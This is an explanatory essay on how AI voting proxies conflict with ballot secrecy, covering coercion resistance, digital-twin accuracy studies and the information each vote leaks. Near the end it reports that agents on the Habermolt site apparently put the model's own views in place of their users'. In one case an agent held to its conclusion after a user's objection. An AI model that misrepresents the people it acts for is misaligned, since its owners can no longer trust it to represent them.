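# Ballot secrecy and AI proxies that vote for their owners

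## What the secret ballot protects, and what an AI voting proxy is

A secret ballot prevents anyone from connecting a vote with the person who cast it. Nearly all democracies use it for public elections. An AI voting proxy is a model that votes for one person, its owner, based on preferences the owner has stated or the model has inferred from the owner's data. Researchers have proposed such proxies mainly because people lack the time to vote on more than a handful of questions a year. A proxy could vote on thousands, and some of those questions might one day concern the instructions given to a superintelligent AI.

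AI voting proxies are in tension with the secret ballot. A proxy needs a good deal of data about its owner's politics, and the owner needs a way to check whether it votes as he or she would. But electoral authorities have worked for more than a century to make sure that voters hold no evidence of how they voted.

### From open voting to the Australian ballot

For centuries most people who had a vote cast it in front of others. They shouted their approval in a crowd, signed their names on a candidate's list, or had their ballots read aloud (Buchstein, *Public Voting and Political Modernization*, 2010). In 1856 Australian colonies began printing identical ballot papers, which each voter marked alone and put in a box. Britain adopted this "Australian ballot" in 1872, American states from 1888, France in 1913, and Prussia in 1919. The reform's opponents included the liberal philosopher John Stuart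 Mill, and a few theorists still defend open voting.

The official ballot paper mattered as much as the privacy. Voting was secret by law in nineteenth-century Germany, but voters had to get their ballot papers from the candidates or their agents, so a poor man could often get only a paper for the candidate the local squire favoured. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) collects several such cases. In France before 1913, officials could tell how someone had voted from the thickness, colour or size of the paper, and they told local notables, who were often the voter's landlord or employer.

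Ballot secrecy entered international law after the Second World War. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) calls for elections "by secret vote or by equivalent free voting procedures". Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a treaty that binds the states that have ratified it, requires a secret ballot and does not mention equivalent procedures. A government that wanted to do without secrecy could perhaps justify that under the Declaration's wording, but it would find this much harder under the Covenant's.

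### Why voters may not give up their secrecy

People can waive most of their rights, as when a patient publishes her medical file. But a voter in a polling station may not choose to vote openly. Buchstein stresses that electoral authorities impose secrecy precisely to stop people from "voluntarily" giving it up. Secrecy is a duty as well as a right because a threat against a voter is hard to enforce if the person making it cannot check how she voted.

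In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that in bargaining, "weakness is often strength". Suppose an agent wants to buy a house, and his board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the agent is in a better position than a buyer who is free to pay more, because pressing him for more is pointless.

A voter who cannot prove how she voted is harder to coerce or bribe. Imagine an employer who threatens to dismiss anyone who votes for the opposition. If his workers can prove how they voted, he will ask for proof and draw his own conclusions about anyone who declines, so even workers who never wanted to prove anything are in trouble. If nobody can prove anything, each worker can vote as she likes and safely lie to him about it, as the Princeton technology-policy centre CITP explains in *Soft Coercion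 and the Secret Ballot*. Bribery fails for the same reason, since a buyer has only the seller's word that he got what he paid for.

Ballot secrecy is stricter than the confidentiality people expect elsewhere. VotingWorks' *The Secret Ballot*, a guide from a maker of voting machines, contrasts it with banking. A bank keeps accounts confidential but can see them itself, and a customer who wants a mortgage can easily prove her balance. With voting, neither the government nor a spouse should be able to find out how someone voted, and the voter should be unable to prove it to them.

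### Ballot privacy, receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

Cryptographers who design electronic voting systems divide secrecy into three properties of increasing strength. The weakest is ballot privacy, which means that nobody learns how a voter voted beyond what the result itself shows. A unanimous result, for example, reveals everyone's vote, and no voting system can prevent that. At an ordinary polling station, voters mark standard ballot papers behind a screen and put them in a box, where they mix with many others, as the election-management reference site ACE Project describes.

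Ballot privacy assumes that voters follow the procedure and do not cooperate with anyone who wants to know their vote. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, points out that ballot privacy no longer guarantees free choice once voters may cooperate. Receipt-freeness addresses this problem. A receipt is evidence a voter can use to convince someone else how they voted, and a receipt-free system does not give voters one, even if they want one.

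A teenager in Minnesota offered his vote on eBay, with bids starting at $10, and nobody bid. The economist Steven Levitt took this as a sign that a single vote is worth almost nothing, because it almost never decides a presidential election. *Understanding the Freakonomics of the Secret Ballot* (2008) offers a simpler explanation, which is that the teenager could not prove he had voted as the buyer wished. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, because vote selling was also a felony, and that alone might have kept bidders away. But people have paid for votes when they could check how the sellers voted.

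Coercion resistance is a stronger protection still. A coercer uses threats or pressure to control another person's vote. A system is coercion-resistant if the voter can still vote freely without the coercer being able to tell whether she obeyed. Suppose a husband tells his wife to photograph her marked ballot. She marks it as he wants and takes the picture, then tells the polling staff that she has spoiled the paper, gets a fresh one and votes her own way. Where the rules allow this exchange, she can disobey without detection, because the photograph doesn't prove which ballot she cast.

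*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) draws the line between the two stronger properties according to what the adversary does. Receipt-freeness deals with someone who only asks for evidence. Coercion resistance deals with someone who gives instructions during the voting, including an instruction to stay at home. The paper uses a formal definition by the cryptographer Ralf Küsters and colleagues, which asks whether the voter has a "counter-strategy", a way of behaving that looks like obedience. Roughly, let *p* be the probability that the coercer decides she obeyed when she really did, and *q* the probability that he decides so when she used the counter-strategy. The system is δ-coercion-resistant if the counter-strategy almost always achieves what she wanted and, whatever the coercer ordered,

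|*p* − *q*| ≤ δ.

The smaller δ is, the less the coercer can learn. It can rarely be zero, because the published result reveals a little. For example, if he ordered the voter to choose a fringe candidate who then received no votes, he knows she disobeyed.

Specialists find the property hard to define. *Secrecy and Verifiability* cites a survey in which Haines and Smyth judged three of four prominent definitions unsuitable. Ordinary voters have also had little chance to try the mechanisms. *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024), a user study of a receipt-free voting system, reports finding only one earlier study that had tested a coercion-resistance mechanism with users.

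Existing elections also fall short of the ideal. A husband can watch his wife fill in a postal ballot, and a voter can film their visit to the booth with a phone. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) calls perfect coercion resistance an illusion for this reason and aims only for protection against simple, personal pressure. It adds that authorities would notice large-scale vote buying and could respond. That is reasonable as long as a vote buyer has to deal with thousands of people, some of whom talk, but it is less reassuring if software can make the deals.

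Buchstein expected online voting to bring a larger shift. When people vote from a phone or a home computer, they become responsible for keeping the vote secret, instead of the authorities. He calls the result an "observable vote", a hybrid of secret and public voting, because the voter can keep it private or let someone watch.

### Landlords and votes in Chile

Chile offers unusually good evidence of how much difference ballot secrecy makes, because it kept party-printed ballots until 1958. Someone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. Many rural voters were *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on a landowner's estate. The landowner could expel them, and life on the estate, though hard, was better than the migrant labour that awaited them outside. Large landowners registered their workers as voters, taught them to sign their names because the law required literacy,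 and went to the polls with them. A law of 31 May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot that carried every party's list.

The economists Baland and Robinson tested whether the landowners had controlled these votes. If they had, the right-wing parties, which the landed elite supported, should have done best where inquilinos were numerous and lost that advantage once the ballot became secret. Baland and Robinson gathered election results and farm census figures for 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They split these municipalities at the median ratio of inquilinos to registered voters and compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965.

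| Municipalities | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More inquilinos than the median | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |
| Fewer inquilinos than the median | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
| Gap between the two groups | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 points |

The right's vote share fell everywhere in those years as the Christian Democrats rose, so the main evidence is the extra 14.1 points it lost where landowners had the most tied workers, not its overall decline. A regression that compares each municipality with itself over time gives a similar result. In 1957, a municipality whose ratio of inquilinos to voters was one standard deviation higher gave the right about 6.1 percentage points more of the vote. By 1965, Baland and Robinson could no longer detect an effect.

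This evidence has weaknesses. Other things could have changed in the eight years between the two elections, when the average number of votes per municipality rose from 2,876 to 7,248. Nobody had recorded voters by occupation, so Baland and Robinson had to assume how many inquilinos were on the register. They tried six sets of assumptions. The estimates almost always kept the same direction but lost statistical significance in some versions, especially when each province was allowed its own trend. Their statement that the difference "completely disappeared" is also slightly too strong, since the raw figures still show a gap of 2.9 points. Even so, it is hard to think of another cause that would have reduced the right's vote so much more in these particular places.

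They also give a reason why landowners, rather than parties, controlled the votes. A party that buys votes one at a time must pay each voter enough to overcome his own preference. A landowner already provides a job that the worker is afraid to lose, so he can control the vote for less and then sell the party a whole estate's worth, as long as he can see how people vote. A follow-up study that Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics* found that land prices fell by about 26% after the reform in the areas where such estates predominated, which suggests that estates had been worth more because votes came with them.

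### Where the idea of a proxy comes from

The case for AI proxies starts from low participation. When Madrid let its citizens vote online on the renovation of one of its main squares, 8% did. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, takes this as a sign that direct democracy is too demanding for people, and proposes "voting avatars", software agents that debate and vote for each citizen.

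Grandi, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, explains the idea through a short story. Sylvia lives in a world where every voter has an avatar, and a central authority has authenticated each avatar to vote for its owner. Each morning she receives the day's political agenda and usually ignores it. Her avatar has trained for years on the votes she casts herself every month, on her emails and social media conversations, and on the talks they have whenever it gets something wrong. One evening she finds that it suggests voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, because it gave weight to dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity. She spends five minutes explaining her real position to it. On another bill she can read the avatar's reasons, which include extracts from her emails to a friend and a list of her past decisions.

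The paper lists data protection and vote buying among the unsolved problems. Grandi remarks that virtually all electronic voting has the data protection problem. This seems to understate it, because Sylvia's avatar holds years of her correspondence, while an ordinary voting server handles only a ballot. He also says that moving decisions to electronic platforms could generate data about people's views and votes that a vote buyer could use. He suggests cryptography as the remedy, and thinks it may be easier to apply to artificial agents than to human voters.

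César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, presented a related idea in a 2018 TED talk. The question-and-answer page that accompanies it, *Augmented Democracy*, describes "digital twins", models with enough data about a person to answer as that person would. A twin would predict how its user would vote on each bill before parliament. Users would supply some of the data actively, by answering questionnaires and correcting wrong predictions, and the rest would come passively from their reading habits, purchases and behaviour on social media. They would keep the data in personal stores and choose a prediction algorithm from an open market, so that no single company held everything. Only the user would see their own predictions, and the public would see totals. Hidalgo wanted these systems to be unofficial and non-binding, so that people could learn by playing with them.

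The two men later tested part of the idea with a colleague. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained six language models on choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policy proposals. The best model correctly predicted about 77% of the choices of participants whose answers it had not seen, compared with 50% by chance. It had only their demographic details and political leaning, so it was closer to a model of a type of voter than of an individual. The paper describes agents that could "potentially vote on their behalf" and concludes that language models were not ready to do this. The models in the experiment are now several generations old.

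Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, propose a more gradual path in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, October 2025). At first a proxy would advise its owner on ballot questions, consulting the owner only when past behaviour did not make the answer clear. They suggest, "far more speculatively", that voters could authorise the proxy to cast their votes. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in a single legislature. They worry that proxies could misread their owners' views, favour the views of the company that built them or be hacked, and that citizens could lose the habit of forming opinions. They do not discuss ballot secrecy.

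No public election has yet been reported to let an AI proxy cast a citizen's vote. In the Canton of Geneva's public consultation *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?*, one proposal describes an AI twin that votes in its owner's place after telling the owner how and why, but presents this as a future possibility. In 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting models for online organisations. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues in *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?* that the US Constitution forbids counting any vote that a human did not explicitly cast. He imagines a state that lets an AI clone fill in ballots after studying the voter's tax returns and streaming accounts. The state defends this on the grounds that colonial Americans often appointed other people to vote for them, as British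 voters still can. Voting through another person reduces secrecy, because the proxy has to know how the voter wants to vote.

### From data to ballot

Most of these designs involve the same six steps, which Sylvia's vote on the Martian refugees can illustrate. First, the system collects data from her emails and conversations, the votes she casts herself, and her corrections. Second, it uses the data to build a profile, the personal part of the proxy, which may be a store of documents, a memory file or a set of model weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) tuned to her. Third, the model combines the text of the visa bill with the profile and outputs either a decision, yes or no, or a question for her. Fourth, the proxy casts a ballot with a credential, the secret key or token that makes the ballot count. Fifth, the authority adds the ballot to the tally. Sixth, Sylvia reviews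 what the proxy did and why, and her corrections go back into the data.

In a paper election, the data, the profile and the decision are all in the voter's head, and there is no review because nobody can find a voter's paper again once it is in the box. The screen and the box therefore only have to protect the ballot and the tally. A proxy carries out the other steps on machines and keeps records of them.

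Three people or organisations might read those records. The owner may read them to find out whether the proxy represents her. The provider is whoever runs the model, the servers or the device on which the proxy works, and may be in much the same position as the bank in VotingWorks' comparison. The third is a coercer, who uses threats, or a vote buyer, who offers money. A coercer does not need to break into anything if he can make the owner or the provider show him what they see.

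An owner has good reason to trust a proxy only if somebody can check how it votes. But anyone who can check can also learn the vote, and a coercer can then demand that they reveal it.

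## How much personal data a faithful proxy needs, and what that data gives away

Sylvia's avatar learned from years of her emails. Grandi assumed it needed them, and Hidalgo expected his twins to draw on their users' purchases and reading habits. Researchers have since tested how much such data helps. They build digital twins of people who have answered long surveys, ask each person and their twin new questions, and compare the answers. Personal data usually makes a twin more accurate, but by how much varies widely. In one large study, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than a model given only facts such as age, income and party.

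### Prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest way to build a twin is to put the personal data in the prompt, the text a language model reads before it answers. For the vote on Martian refugees, the prompt would contain Sylvia's emails or a summary of them, the text of the bill, and an instruction to answer as she would. Everyone's twin uses the same model. Sylvia's profile is an ordinary document that she, or anyone else who gets hold of it, can read and correct.

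With retrieval, the data stays in a separate store. A search program, which can match by shared words or similar meaning, finds the few items relevant to the question, such as Sylvia's emails about migration, and adds only those to the prompt. The model then receives less of her data at each vote, although whoever runs the store still holds all of it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on examples. Retraining a whole model for each citizen would cost too much, so developers usually freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. Anyone who has Sylvia's additional weights can find out her opinions by running the model with them and asking it questions, even though the weights themselves are unreadable. In practice, researchers mostly fine-tune a single model on many people, so that it learns how different kinds of people answer, and then describe each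 individual in the prompt.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues, mostly at Columbia Business School, tested the prompt method in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025). They used a panel of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. To create a person's digital twin, they put all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. People and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes ranging from willingness to share a news article to views on whether the government should regulate pricing. The team preregistered the studies, fixing its questions and measures before collecting the data.

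Accuracy in this study is 1 − *d*/range, where *d* is the average distance between the twins' answers and the humans' answers. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when its human answered 5 therefore scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748 over all outcomes. Random answers would score 0.629, since a random point on a scale is often not far from the right one. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the score. A twin that had only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, according to figures quoted in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026).

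Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans', which measures whether people who give high answers have twins that do the same. It averaged only 0.197, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but it rose when the twins had more personal data.

A model can score higher on accuracy than another model that is better at telling people apart. Suppose half of a group answers 4 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone has an accuracy of 0.92. Another model answers 5 for everyone who said 4, and 6 for everyone who said 5. Its correlation is 1 because it sorts people perfectly, but its accuracy is only 0.83 because every answer is a point too high. Personal data mostly helps with the sorting. Accuracy has less room to rise, because a model can guess the common answers without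 knowing anything about the individuals. On one of the Columbia outcomes, a feeling of lacking control, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and the accuracy from 0.892 to 0.907.

Sorting people correctly matters more for a voting proxy. If three-quarters of citizens favour a bill, a model that votes yes for everybody is 75% accurate but misrepresents everyone else. An owner most needs her own proxy when she disagrees with the majority, so a correlation of 0.2 is discouraging. Correlations were even lower for political outcomes, although only 12 of the 164 outcomes were political. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

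The twins also erred in consistent directions. They were more willing than their humans to pay taxes to improve healthcare, more favourable to government regulation of fees, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Millions of proxies running on the same model would share these errors, so the errors would not cancel out in an election.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in published twins from the same panel. One test measured framing, where the wording of a choice changes what people choose. The twins reproduced the average effect reasonably well, at 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for the humans. After removing that shared effect, the researchers found a correlation of 0.003 between individual people and their twins.

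### Interviews, household panels and newer models

Twins did better in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), for which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, about everything from their childhood to current social issues. In the study's latest revision, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict the participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. With demographics alone, it matched 60.4% of answers exactly, barely above the 59.3% achieved by always choosing the most common answer. Interviews raised this to 69.4%, and interviews together with other survey answers raised it to 72.8%.

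When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time. Rich data therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between a demographic guess and a person's own consistency. A proxy could match a person's answers somewhat more often than the person does. Suppose someone has a settled view on every yes/no question but reports it only 88% of the time. Her two sets of answers will agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), while a model that always gave her settled view would match either set 88% of the time.

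Fine-tuning helped further. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, reached 75.2% after training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions it had to predict. The same training with only demographics gave 62.2%, so intimate data did matter here.

The Columbia twins gained so little partly because they were scored on exact matches, with no credit for a near miss. The kind of data probably matters too. More than half of the Columbia questions came from personality tests, and the new studies asked about topics such as luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues asked people about their lives and social views, then predicted their attitudes to politics, religion and family.

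The models in the Brazilian experiment of Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo knew only people's demographics and political leaning. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, reports that the fine-tuned models were about 70–77% accurate and usually beat the rule that left-wingers always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wingers Bolsonaro's. Even when both proposals came from the same candidate, so that party loyalty gave no guidance, the models were right 65–77% of the time. But they had trained on other participants' choices among the same 67 proposals, and could learn which ones were popular. A proxy facing a new bill has no such help, so these results don't show that it could manage with so little personal data. All the models, including LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, predicted liberals better than conservatives.

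Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from data collected for other purposes. They took 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, and gave three open models between 38 and 766 answers per person. On average, the full data raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the correlation by about 0.22. In the runs where they compared questions by difficulty, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the third where a model without personal data did worst and by 2.2 points on the third where it did best. They conclude that any firm with a long record of customer surveys could build twins of its customers. Those customers may never have thought of the surveys as political.

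Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in a Dutch test, reported in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, which used people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal data, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a summary and retrieved earlier answers. Politics and values were among the subjects on which twins came closest to the humans, but this comparison measured the spread of answers across a group, which twins can match while giving the wrong answers for individuals. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the Columbia result.

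The table shows the main comparisons. The scoring differs, so each row makes sense only by itself.

| Study | Model | Scoring | Demographics only | Richest data |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Closeness | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Qwen 3 (one set-up) | Closeness, or exact match for categories | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Exact match | 50.7% | 53.1% |
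| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Exact match | 60.4% | 72.8% |

Stronger models have improved accuracy less than one might expect. In the Columbia tests, GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-5 overall. In the Dutch panel, the best results of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within three percentage points of each other. Wang and colleagues tested twins on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, a subject that should suit them. The correlation with individuals rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, and fell slightly between two generations of Qwen.

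The interview study may be an exception. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, an earlier version reached 86% of the participants' own consistency, while the figures with Claude Opus 5.5 work out to 92%. Other changes to the study may explain some of the increase, but better models may also get more out of a long interview.

### What others can already infer

Data that helps a proxy predict its owner's votes can help other people predict them too. In *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022) argue that such inference already weakens ballot secrecy, even without proxies. They imagine an American state that has just held a referendum on banning same-sex marriage. Public registers show who voted, but not how. Mary's landlord is a devout Catholic who wants Catholic tenants. He hires a data company, which combines the register with the tenants' social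 media posts and purchased consumer data, and reports a 92% chance that Mary voted against the ban.

In one version of the story, the landlord tells the other tenants about the report. They stop talking to Mary, and after three months she moves out. In another, he keeps the report to himself and evicts her on a pretext, such as a slightly late rent payment. Mary did vote as the company thought, but nobody needed to be certain of it, and 92% was enough for her neighbours to stop talking to her.

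Mainz and colleagues give three reasons why employment and tenancy laws are not enough to protect people from this sort of punishment without the secret ballot. No such law stops neighbours or colleagues from shunning someone. Landlords can lie about their reasons, as employers do when they dismiss women for being pregnant. And some voters are neither tenants nor employees.

The reply about lying seems the strongest. A law against political evictions helps Mary only if she can prove why the landlord evicted her, whereas real secrecy would have prevented him from having the motive. The reply about other voters is weaker, because someone with no landlord or employer cannot lose a home or a job this way.

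The 92% figure comes from the story rather than from a measurement. Mainz and colleagues cite studies that reached 60–70% accuracy in predicting voting intentions in a multi-party system from Facebook likes, and 82.5% for the 2016 American presidential election. They also mention a polling tool that gave a 97% chance of a Democratic vote, but for a woman who fitted a long and very specific description. They accept that inference works well only for some voters, especially stereotypical ones.

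They also concede that inference does not make vote buying possible, because a seller can always vote against the prediction. The same point limits coercion. If Mary had obeyed her landlord and voted for the ban, the company would still have reported 92%, since none of its data came from her ballot. He can punish her for being the sort of person she is, but that gives her little reason to vote differently. She could stay at home instead, and he could confirm that from the register. A proxy changes this because its records contain the vote itself.

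In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, could guess users' political alignment from their posts on subjects other than politics. They used posts by 3,511 Debate.org users who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by 1,992 Reddit users, whom they classified by the partisan forum where other members regularly upvoted them.

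The results are F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it names a party with how many of that party's supporters it finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. With openly political posts it scored 0.750 and 0.829, so leaving out politics lowered the scores surprisingly little. On Debate.org, posts about religion (0.742), science (0.698) and health (0.687) revealed more about a user's party than posts about sport, music or films. On Reddit, the score for a user's non-political posts in a single forum was only 0.606, but it rose to 0.799 when Lee and colleagues combined the model's most confident guesses across several posts.

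The Reddit figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the party of someone whom partisans consistently applaud is easier to infer than most people's. Knowing a person's party also doesn't establish how they would vote on a particular bill. Still, the model needed no special training, and anyone with access to Sylvia's emails could try the same thing.

### How many bits a vote reveals

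Someone who sees a proxy's output learns for certain how the ballot was cast, because the proxy's choice is the ballot. They also learn what the owner probably thinks, and how much the output reveals about her views can be measured using information theory.

Suppose that both answers to a yes/no question are equally likely beforehand. Learning the owner's view would then supply exactly one bit of information. Suppose also that the proxy matches her view with probability *a*, and makes mistakes in both directions equally often. The uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the proxy's choice is the binary entropy

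*H*(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*),

so the choice reveals 1 − *H*(*a*) bits. At an accuracy of 75%, an observer who sees a yes goes from even odds to being 75% sure that she agrees. *H*(0.75) is 0.81, and the vote has revealed 0.19 bits.

| Accuracy of the proxy | Wrong votes in 1,000 | Bits revealed per vote |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 500 | 0 |
| 75% | 250 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.53 |
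| 99% | 10 | 0.92 |

By the same formula, a guess about Mary's vote that is 92% likely to be right reveals 0.60 bits if her vote was an even bet beforehand. A proxy that gets a quarter of its votes wrong reveals much less about its owner's views, but few people would want one. Most would want a proxy that makes only ten mistakes in a thousand votes, and that proxy reveals almost everything about its owner's views.

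The formula does not hold for lopsided questions. If 75% of people favour a bill, a proxy that votes yes for everyone is right 75% of the time and reveals nothing about any of them. We can therefore infer little about privacy from the high accuracy of the Columbia twins. Only the accuracy a proxy gains from knowing its owner reveals anything about her, and she needs her own proxy only for that gain.

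Small leaks add up over thousands of votes. Suppose a person leans toward one of two sides, and each of her proxy's votes matches her leaning with a probability of 75%, independently of the others. An observer who goes by the majority of 25 votes will identify her leaning correctly 99.7% of the time. Real votes are less independent, because a proxy that has misunderstood its owner will repeat the same mistake, and more votes will not correct the observer's impression. But a proxy that is roughly right about its owner would soon reveal which side she is on, even if many of its votes were wrong.

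### Collecting less data

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the data it needs for its purpose. The twin studies give it some support. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between using the full 128,000 characters and using a summary of about 13,000. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a compact learned profile did better than the full transcript of a person's survey answers. With the small model GPT-5.4-nano, the profile raised exact accuracy from 0.573 to 0.623 in one survey wave and from 0.558 to 0.626 in the other. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) concludes from earlier work that accuracy depends on how one organises a person's history as well as how much of it one keeps.

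Summaries did worse in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study. With all the data, raw answers beat a written summary for every model, by up to 9.8 percentage points. Summaries blurred details, and one turned the lowest of six possible ratings into a plain "does not". But in this study, too, about three-quarters of the questions were enough to get most of the gain in accuracy, and questions chosen at random worked about as well as those on which people differed most.

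A voting proxy may also need narrower data than a twin that must answer questions about anything. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash received only the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German voters and recommended a party to each. It chose the same party as an expert model for just under 70% of them. In just over 10% of cases, its advice risked sending voters to a party that did not fit their views. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites Small and colleagues (2023), who found that models could accurately predict people's votes on new policy statements from their earlier votes.

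A questionnaire and some past votes might therefore serve Sylvia better than years of her correspondence, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly. However, the secret ballot is meant to keep those past votes private.

Collecting less data would protect Sylvia's privacy about her health, her friendships and whatever else is in her emails, but it would not protect her votes. A 13,000-character profile reveals as much about her views on an evenly split question as a 128,000-character one if it predicts them equally well. Producing the short profile also requires processing the long record, though her own device could perhaps do this and then delete the original. Deleting only the openly political messages would not be enough if religion and health reveal as much as Lee and colleagues found.

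Park has compared a person's agent to genomic data, which should belong to the person it describes and stay under that person's control. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, his team has not released its agents to the public. Researchers must apply for access, and participants can see in a log what their agents are doing.

### Owners who hold back

Owners can also minimise data themselves, by telling their proxies less. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob, who have to agree on a weekend activity. Each has a preference θ, a point on a scale from quiet to sociable. Each proxy starts from μ, the model's general idea of what people like, and moves towards its owner's preference as the owner reveals more. On average it ends up at

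λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ goes from 0, if the owner reveals nothing, to 1, if the owner reveals everything. The joint decision is the average of the two proxies' positions. Each owner wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and his or her own preference, plus a cost of revealing information that rises more and more steeply.

Suppose μ is 0, Alice's preference is 1, and she has revealed nothing yet. If Bob has revealed nothing either, the decision is 0, and a small increase in Alice's λ reduces her loss at a rate of 1. If Bob's preference is −1 and his λ is 0.5, the decision moves away from her preference to −0.25, and the rate rises to 1.25. If Bob shares her preference and his λ is still 0.5, the decision moves to 0.25 and the rate falls to 0.75.

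People who disagree reveal more to stop each other, and people who agree reveal less because each relies on the others to do it. Someone whose preference is close to μ reveals nothing, because the default already suits her. Nobody reveals everything, but this follows directly from Chen and colleagues' assumption that full disclosure has an infinite cost.

In the paper's model, owners limit what they tell their proxies because communicating takes effort. The paper mentions privacy only as a possible extension, and including it would probably change the game in a large electorate. When the decision is an average over millions of proxies, no owner can move it noticeably, so owners gain almost nothing by revealing more, while the danger of exposure is as great as before. Communicating could still take little effort for people whose proxies can read their emails, but their fear of exposure would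 be harder to remove.

It would also fall unevenly. In the original game, the people whose views are furthest from the model's default have the most to gain by explaining them. In Mary's building, the tenant with the unusual opinion also has the most reason to keep it from her proxy. If she does, the proxy will vote much as the underlying model would for anybody, with that model's slant on taxes or regulation. Her more conventional neighbours can tell their proxies everything and have their views represented properly.

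## How checking a proxy creates a receipt that can be sold or demanded

An owner can discover that her proxy votes much like everyone else's only by looking at what it does. Grandi therefore expects a working avatar to explain its votes to its owner in terms she finds convincing, as Sylvia's did. But the owner could then show those explanations to someone else.

### Habermolt and its users

The best evidence so far on how people check such agents comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. The site holds no elections, but its agents write opinions on a question, propose statements that the whole group might accept, and rank those statements. A voting rule then picks a winner from the rankings. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions on the site.

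An agent first interviews its user in a chat and writes what it learns into a single plain-text document, its memory. It then goes through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets, joins those where its memory seems to contain enough information, and writes an opinion of a few sentences in each. The user does not have to take part or even know that the deliberation exists.

Afterwards the user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement the agent has proposed, and the site recalculates the result at once. Editing an opinion affects one deliberation, while editing the memory affects everything the agent does from then on. Editing the memory doesn't change opinions the agent has already given, so the user has to find and correct those one by one.

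Users had good reason to check their agents' opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649, on a scale where 1 means identical), though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view was replacing the users'. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

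Some of the corrections were small. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another complained that they didn't understand the opinion at all. A third objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

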